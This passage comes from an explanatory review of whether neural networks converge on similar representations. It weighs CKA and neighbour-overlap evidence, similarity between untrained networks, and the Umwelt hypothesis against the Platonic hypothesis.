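When they chose the middle or last layer in advance, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that it is still an open question whether the whole arrangement converges. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results cover only three model sizes each, so they are weak evidence about size, but they clearly show how much the correction can change a result.

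Huh and colleagues limited extreme activations before comparing models, a smaller choice that had an even larger effect. Without that step, the trends in the middle layers of BLOOMZ reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. This is only one model family at one depth, but it is a reason for caution about neighbour overlap, the measure that had held up after the correction for chance.

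Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse that Koepke's group found at least partly to the size of the collection. The ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection are closer together, so the score depends on finer distinctions. In their own test, doubling the collection reduced the overlap by about a third for a vision model and a language model, by about 14% for two vision models, and by less than 1% for two Pythia models with different seeds. A larger collection can therefore lower the score, but the differences between these pairs support the conclusion that training on pictures and training on text produce different fine structure.

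The idealised argument for the Platonic hypothesis implies that networks agree on the distance between every pair of inputs, while most of its evidence concerns whether they agree on which inputs are close neighbours. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the hypothesis until its supporters specify what they are comparing and which differences they ignore. As in comparisons with brains, a flexible enough linear map can make almost any two networks match.

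Even a perfect match would not show what the networks represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply an old problem from the philosophy of mind. Suppose an internal state occurs when a system sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent anything that looks like a dog. Finding the same state in a second network doesn't help us decide between these interpretations. They recommend studying how the rest of the network uses the state. They think the present evidence supports only the claim that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

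### Untrained networks

Architecture can also make networks look alike before training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between models with random weights. Neighbour overlap was also lower for trained models (0.435) than for untrained ones (0.592). Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity comes from the transformer design, and that training makes models less alike.

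The result shows that two networks can score high without any learning, so a high raw score between two trained language models is poor evidence that they have learned the same things. Shuffling the inputs does not correct for this, because two untrained networks that process the same questions may match for reasons other than chance. A random network often gives similar activations to similar inputs, so questions with the same format or many of the same words may end up close together in both networks, even though neither has a feature for anything the questions are about.

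Training can remove some similarities between networks and create others, so even if networks are more alike before training than after it, the similarities between trained networks are not necessarily left over from their design. For example, the attention heads that copy earlier tokens in the Pythia models appeared only during training.

The size of the gap also seems to depend on how researchers compare the models. Elsewhere in the same paper, trained models have an average CKA above 0.8, presumably because those comparisons used different layers. In vision models, Kapoor and colleagues found the opposite order at most depths.

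The choice of measure can reverse the order too. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared Qwen2-0.5B with FLAN-T5, before and after training:

| Measure, middle layers | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low CKA after training to a few very large activations that dominate the score. Neighbour overlap is less sensitive to these activations, so they can't fully explain why Usama and Chang found untrained models more alike than trained ones by both measures. The inputs may account for some of the difference, because Usama and Chang used whole questions while Cárdenas Piepereit used a small set of related concepts.

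The August study also tested whether models with similar architectures have more similar representations. Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral process each token using only the tokens before it, while the part of FLAN-T5 that the study compared uses the tokens on both sides. By CKA, the first three models scored between 0.16 and 0.42 with each other and no more than 0.11 with FLAN-T5. By neighbour overlap, they scored between 0.19 and 0.43 with each other and between 0.10 and 0.40 with FLAN-T5, so the test was inconclusive. FLAN-T5 was also the only model of its kind in the comparison, so any peculiarity of that model would look like an effect of its type of architecture.

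Untrained networks are less of a problem for comparisons between pictures and text. There is little reason to expect a random vision network and a random language network to match pictures with the same captions, since their inputs are so different. The match that Huh and colleagues found between vision and language networks is small, but it is harder to attribute to a shared design than a much higher score between two language models would be.

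Usama and Chang report another result that does not fit the Platonic hypothesis well. Average CKA was higher on questions that most models got wrong (0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830). If models became alike by getting the world right, the opposite should be true. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. They suggest that few methods solve a mathematical problem, while a common-sense question can be answered in many ways. That would fit the contravariance principle, though they thought of the explanation after seeing the result.

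### Overlapping worlds

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that an animal can perceive and that matters to it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to people, but it cannot see red. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to brains and artificial networks, arguing that a system's representations depend on its constraints, including its senses, surroundings, goals and energy supply. For an artificial network, the main constraints are its architecture, training data and objective.

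Systems should then have similar representations where their constraints overlap and different ones elsewhere. Bosch and colleagues do not deny that some features may be universal. Sight, touch and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle, for example, so every animal that moves might represent one. The two hypotheses differ in what they imply about the rest:

| Question | Platonic hypothesis | Umwelt hypothesis |
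|---|---|---|
| Why do systems agree? | They model the same reality | Their constraints overlap |
| Why do they differ? | They lack capacity, data or information | They suit different constraints |
| What happens as networks and datasets grow? | The differences shrink | The differences remain where constraints differ |
| What would we find in systems with very different senses and goals? | The same representation, given enough information | Separate groups of representations |

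Bosch and colleagues support their view by pointing to differences that follow a pattern. People recognise objects mainly by shape, while standard image classifiers rely more on texture. Species differ in ways that suit their lives, and experience changes how a person's brain responds to text or cars. Bosch and colleagues would expect these differences to be haphazard if they were only errors on the way to a single best model.

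This argument is weaker against Huh and colleagues than it first appears. They already accept that systems with different information will differ, and such differences would have a pattern too. Their claim is about what happens as capacity, data and the range of tasks increase, which a comparison of today's systems cannot settle. The findings of Koepke and colleagues are more relevant, because the newer language models did not close the gap with vision models and longer captions closed only part of it. Koepke and colleagues also describe pictures and text as overlapping Umwelten. But they did not scale up the vision and language sides together, so they have not ruled out further convergence.

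The Umwelt hypothesis is easy to fit to any result. It can explain any agreement between two systems by overlapping constraints and any difference by a constraint that differed. Bosch and colleagues, for example, explain the repeated evolution of photoreceptors by constraints that overlap "on a deeper structural level", though light-sensitive cells may have evolved only once. The hypothesis becomes testable only if researchers state in advance which constraints matter for a feature and then vary them.

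The networks compared so far vary little. Most are convolutional networks or transformers, trained on photographs people took or text people wrote, for tasks people care about. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preference for human-like systems and the available computer chips may also make designs more similar. Bosch and colleagues suggest training networks on smell or echolocation, with other architectures and objectives, with limits on energy, and inside bodies that act. If those networks' representations still converged with those of today's models as the networks grew, the Platonic hypothesis would have much stronger support than it does now.

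The Umwelt hypothesis falls between the views of Conway Morris and Gould. Like Conway Morris, Bosch and colleagues regard shared forms as good solutions to shared problems. In one respect, their view is closer to his than the Platonic hypothesis is, because sharks and dolphins converged on a shape that suits fast swimming, not one that suits every animal. Like Gould, they think the way a system is built limits what it can become, so agreement between systems built alike may not extend to systems built differently. But they explain differences mainly as adaptations, while Gould gave a large role to accident.

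Bosch and colleagues may give accident too small a role. Their evidence includes differences between networks that began with different random weights. Such networks can have the same architecture, data and objective, and random starting weights are not a constraint that a representation could adapt to, so these differences look more like Gould's contingency.
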